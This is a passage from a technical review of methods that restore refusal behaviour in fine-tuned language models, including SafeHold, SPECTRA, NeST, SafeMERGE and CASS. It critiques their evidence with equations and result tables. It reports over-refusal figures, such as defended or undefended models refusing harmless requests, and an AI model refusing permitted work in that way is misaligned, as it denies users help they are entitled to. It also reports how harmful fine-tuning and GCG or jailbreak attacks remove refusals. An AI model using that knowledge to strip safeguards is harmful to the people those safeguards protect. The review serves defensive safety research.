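Training on harmless data can also remove refusals, but a probe for harmful requests should give such data a low risk score and so loosen the penalty. Goel and colleagues report that their method preserves safety in this case too. The minimum penalty may be responsible, and a run with $\beta$ held at $\beta_{\min}$ throughout would show whether the risk score adds anything.

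### Protecting a refusal beyond its first word

SafeHold, the defence proposed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, combines a constraint on the output with practice at refusing. It assumes that a company lets customers fine-tune its model but controls the training procedure. The company keeps eight harmful prompts of its own. At every update, one added term holds the model's predictions for the first word of its reply close to the original model's, and another trains it to produce a complete, fixed refusal:

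$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first word}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full refusal}}.$$

The researchers tested five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples submitted by an imagined customer. SafeHold brought the probability of opening with a refusal, which harmful training had cut to 0.07 or less, back to between 0.34 and 0.77. They express this as the share of the loss recovered,

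$$\frac{p_{\text{defended}} - p_{\text{undefended}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after harmful training and 0.59 with the defence, so the defence recovered 0.54 of the 0.81 lost, or 67 per cent. Across the five models, the share recovered ranged from 63 to 83 per cent.

A model can open with a refusal and still supply harmful content. In a version of the same Qwen model trained on harmful cybersecurity data, 32 requests had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of these cases the model began by refusing and then supplied the harmful content. The share of harmful answers is therefore a better measure than the recovered probability. The table gives averages over the five models and three sets of requests for malicious code. These requests also test whether the protection carries over to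 a different subject, because the customer's data and the eight prompts were more general.

| Defence during harmful training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-word predictions held in place | 71.9% |
| The same, plus training on the first word of a refusal | 61.7% |
| Training on the full refusal only | 43.3% |
| Both parts of SafeHold | 23.1% |
| *Original model, no harmful training* | *52.0%* |

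The original models answered 52.0 per cent of these requests, more than twice as many as the defended ones, so SafeHold must have taught the models to refuse requests they used to answer. The share that the defended models answered also fell as training continued, from 36.3 per cent after 300 updates to 23.1 per cent after 600, even though the second half of training repeated the harmful examples. Repeated practice at refusing would produce that pattern. SafeHold may also preserve some of the old mechanism, but these results can't separate the two effects.

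Internal measurements are only slightly more informative. The defence reduced the average rotation of the harmfulness direction from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees, but any training that keeps a model closer to the original would tend to do this. The researchers also tracked neurons that are more active on harmful requests. Harmful training reduced activity in 44 to 55 per cent of them, about what would be expected if each neuron's activity were equally likely to rise or fall. Of the neurons whose activity fell, 63 to 77 per cent were more active under SafeHold. But neurons selected because their activity fell will tend to be more active in any model that has changed less. Running the same test on randomly chosen neurons would show how much of this recovery is specific to safety.

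SafeHold's reported effects on ability are surprisingly good. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the average score was 42.0 per cent for the original models, 38.2 after undefended training and 48.4 with SafeHold. Practising a single refusal should not make a model better at programming, so the gain may reflect a change in how the models format their answers. The undefended models also refused 59 per cent of harmless requests that look dangerous, while answering 95 per cent of harmful ones. That combination is hard to explain, and it makes SafeHold's low 2.7 per cent rate of needless refusals less convincing until another team repeats the evaluation.

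### Writing the refusal direction back into the weights

A repair that involves no training avoids some of these problems, because it can't teach a model new refusals from examples. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction $r$ from an original chat model and write it into the weights of a version specialised in medicine, law or finance. They call the method SPECTRA. It changes an output matrix $W$ in one layer to

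$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W,$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions of the layer's output on harmful prompts. If the layer's output was $h = Wx$, it becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\, r.$$

The added amount grows with how strongly the layer already writes along $r$ within those directions. Harmful prompts should therefore be pushed strongly towards refusal, and harmless ones only slightly.

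Before applying the repair, Chhabra and colleagues investigated where a medical version of Llama 2 7B had lost its refusal signal. At layer 13, the amount written along the refusal direction on harmful prompts had fallen by roughly a quarter. With subscript 1 for the original model and 2 for the medical one, the drop splits into two parts:

$$W_1x_1 - W_2x_2 = (W_1 - W_2)\,x_2 + W_1\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

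The first part comes from changes to the layer's own weights and the second from changes to its input. Almost none of the drop came from the weights. Layer 13 could still write the signal, but earlier layers were supplying less of the input it relies on. Freezing layer 13 would not have prevented this loss, and strengthening the layer compensates for the weaker input but does not restore it.

The original model's direction also worked better than the medical model's own. In a simpler version of the repair, without $\Pi$, the original direction cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, from 31 to 4 per cent. The medical model's direction cut it only to 25 per cent. Chhabra and colleagues found that training had eroded both directions by similar amounts, so erosion doesn't explain the difference. At the last position of the prompt,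 where the model predicts its first word, the update along the original direction was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, while the update along the medical model's direction was only weakly selective. However, the procedure took the two directions from different positions in the prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the position.

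The full method gave these changes in the share of harmful requests answered:

| Specialised model | Plain requests | GCG attack | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
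| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Four of the five models refused nearly all plain harmful requests before the repair, so for them SPECTRA mostly added resistance to attacks. It restored refusals most clearly in the finance version of Gemma. The gains on specialist requests are valuable because the method uses no safety data from those fields. Results varied, though, and two of the other attacks on the finance version of Llama succeeded as often as before. The researchers also tuned the strength $\alpha$ and the number of directions in $\Pi$ for each model, so a strict test would use attacks that were not used in the tuning.

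The models lost little ability. Most scores on general and specialist tests changed by less than 3 points, and the largest drop was 5 points, by the finance version of Gemma on reading questions. Needless refusals of ordinary instructions rose by 0.2 points on average. The changes were larger in longer conversations, where the finance version of Gemma got worse at remembering instructions and the medical version got better. All the models were poor at this test to begin with.

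The repair suggests that the later layers of the specialised models still respond to the old direction. In the toy model, where refusal requires $w\,r > c$, specialisation has reduced the signal $r$ and the repair raises it again. A larger signal could also make up for a weakened connection $w$. The test proposed earlier, adding the same amount of the direction to both models, would show whether the later layers respond as strongly as before.

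### Reusing a list of safety neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores even less of the original mechanism. It trains a probe on the MLP activations in each layer of an assistant and selects the neurons that contribute most to classifying a prompt as harmful. It then groups neurons with similar activity and trains one shared correction for each group while freezing the rest of the model. The training set has 20,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half ordinary questions with helpful answers.

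To repair a specialised version of the assistant, the method reuses the list of neurons and their groups but retrains the corrections. It was tested on ten publicly available variants, including models for medical consultation, Russian and programming. The tests measured the share of 1,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded.

| Original assistant | Variant's speciality | Original | Variant | Variant after NeST |
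|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Chinese, reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% | 0.5% |
| *Average of all ten* | | *44.5%* | *53.8%* | *0.8%* |

The training used only direct harmful requests, so jailbreaks test whether the safety behaviour generalises. Behrouzi and colleagues report that NeST preserves core reasoning and knowledge. For a repaired medical model, the side effect that matters most is any loss of medical skill.

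As with SafeHold, the repaired models are far safer than the assistants they came from, so the method must have added something new. The stored list of neurons determines where to train, and it can be useful even if specialisation has changed what those neurons do. Like SafeReAct, NeST shows that refusals are easy to strengthen after specialisation, but it doesn't show that the old mechanism survived.

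A better test would compare training the stored neurons with training the same number of random neurons in the same layers, and with training neurons found by repeating the search in each specialised model. If the stored neurons worked as well as the newly found ones and much better than random ones, they would probably have kept some of their role. In the SafeEvo experiments, training random neurons achieved most of the benefit, which is a reason for caution. Behrouzi and colleagues compare NeST with a minimal form of LoRA on the original assistants. NeST leaves 1.1 per cent of attacks successful, against 7.6 per cent for LoRA, and trains about a tenth as many parameters. This comparison doesn't isolate the choice of neurons, because LoRA's corrections differ in form as well as location.

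### Adding and averaging models

Developers can also combine fine-tuned models without training them again. Merging works on task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}.$$

If a model has only two weights, (2, 5), and safety training changes them to (2, 7), the safety vector is (0, 2). If separate medical training changes the original weights to (3, 4), the medical vector is (1, −1). Adding both vectors to the original weights gives (3, 6), which keeps the whole medical change to the first weight but only half of the safety change to the second. Averaging the two tuned models gives (2.5, 5.5), which keeps a quarter of the safety change.

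Real networks don't respond to changes in their weights this simply. If a model refuses only when an internal signal passes a threshold, losing half the safety change might have no visible effect or end refusals altogether. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues reported that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with the expertise developers wanted.

Merging can also be used to restore safety behaviour. SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) mixes weights from an aligned model back into selected layers of a fine-tuned one. If this restored refusals, it would suggest that the loss occurred in those layers. Two teams promoting other methods have tested SafeMERGE, with poor results. In the SafeHold experiments, it reduced harmful answers after harmful training only from 95.1 to 82.8 per cent. The average score on programming problems was 34.5 per cent, about 4 points below the undefended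 models. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, SafeMERGE raised needless refusals of ordinary instructions by 15 points on average.

These results are only weak evidence against merging as a repair, because researchers have little incentive to tune a method that competes with their own, and training only on harmful examples is a severe test. But the finding about layer 13 suggests that such a repair could miss the damage, since the layer where a refusal signal looks weak may be intact and the damage may be in an earlier layer.

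### Does low overlap protect safety?

If different tasks depend on different parts, merging should do less damage when each task vector changes only the parts its own task uses. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, build a filter on this idea. They run each fine-tuned model on a small set of examples from its task and score every MLP neuron by the average size of its contribution to the residual stream,

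$$I_j = \text{mean}\big(|m_j|\big) \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert,$$

where $m_j$ is the neuron's activity and $w_j$ is the vector it writes. Outside the highest-scoring neurons and heads, they set the task vector to zero, which returns those components to their state before fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, suppose that medical questions rely only on the first weight. Filtering the medical vector turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the merged model becomes (3, 7), with both changes intact. If the second weight did matter for medicine, the filter would protect safety at the expense of medical skill.

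To see whether tasks really do use different neurons, the team examined one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on coding, instruction following, mathematics and safety. The most active fifth of the neurons hardly overlapped from task to task, with Jaccard indices near zero. This is lower than chance would produce, since two random selections of a fifth of the neurons would have an index of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04} \approx 0.11.$$

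Li and Subramani also found that neurons differ greatly between tasks, so some separation is plausible. But an overlap below chance is surprising for tasks as closely related as coding and mathematics, and is worth checking in other models. For attention heads, the filter scores each head by how far its contribution to a task departs from its average over all tasks, because many heads are active on every task. This favours heads that differ between tasks, so any low overlap among the selected heads is partly a result of the selection method.

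Filtering does improve merging in general. When the team merged models for 20 image-classification tasks by simple addition, filtering raised average accuracy from 61.4 to 65.3 per cent in one vision model and from 65.0 to 70.0 per cent in another. With the strongest other merging method, the gains were about 1 point. The team also reports improvements in language models, including merges of Qwen2.5 models in which safety is one of four tasks. But an average over four tasks can rise while safety falls, so these results are weak evidence that low overlap protects refusals.

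There is also reason to doubt that it would. The filter keeps a mathematics update away from neurons that are highly active on safety prompts, but the update can still change the signals those neurons receive, as medical training did for layer 13 of Llama 2. Activity on harmful prompts also doesn't show that a neuron matters for refusing.

A second version of the method, CASS-Tuning, could provide a direct test. It applies the filter during fine-tuning, so that training on a task can change only the components that were active on it beforehand. This assumes that fine-tuning mostly amplifies pathways the model already has, though Chen and colleagues' results count against that for tasks that are new to the model. For a task the model already does fairly well, researchers could fine-tune one assistant this way on harmless data, fine-tune another on the same data while changing an equal number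 of randomly chosen components, and count refusals in both. If only the first assistant kept refusing, low overlap would be protecting the behaviour. If both did, the protection would come from changing fewer weights.
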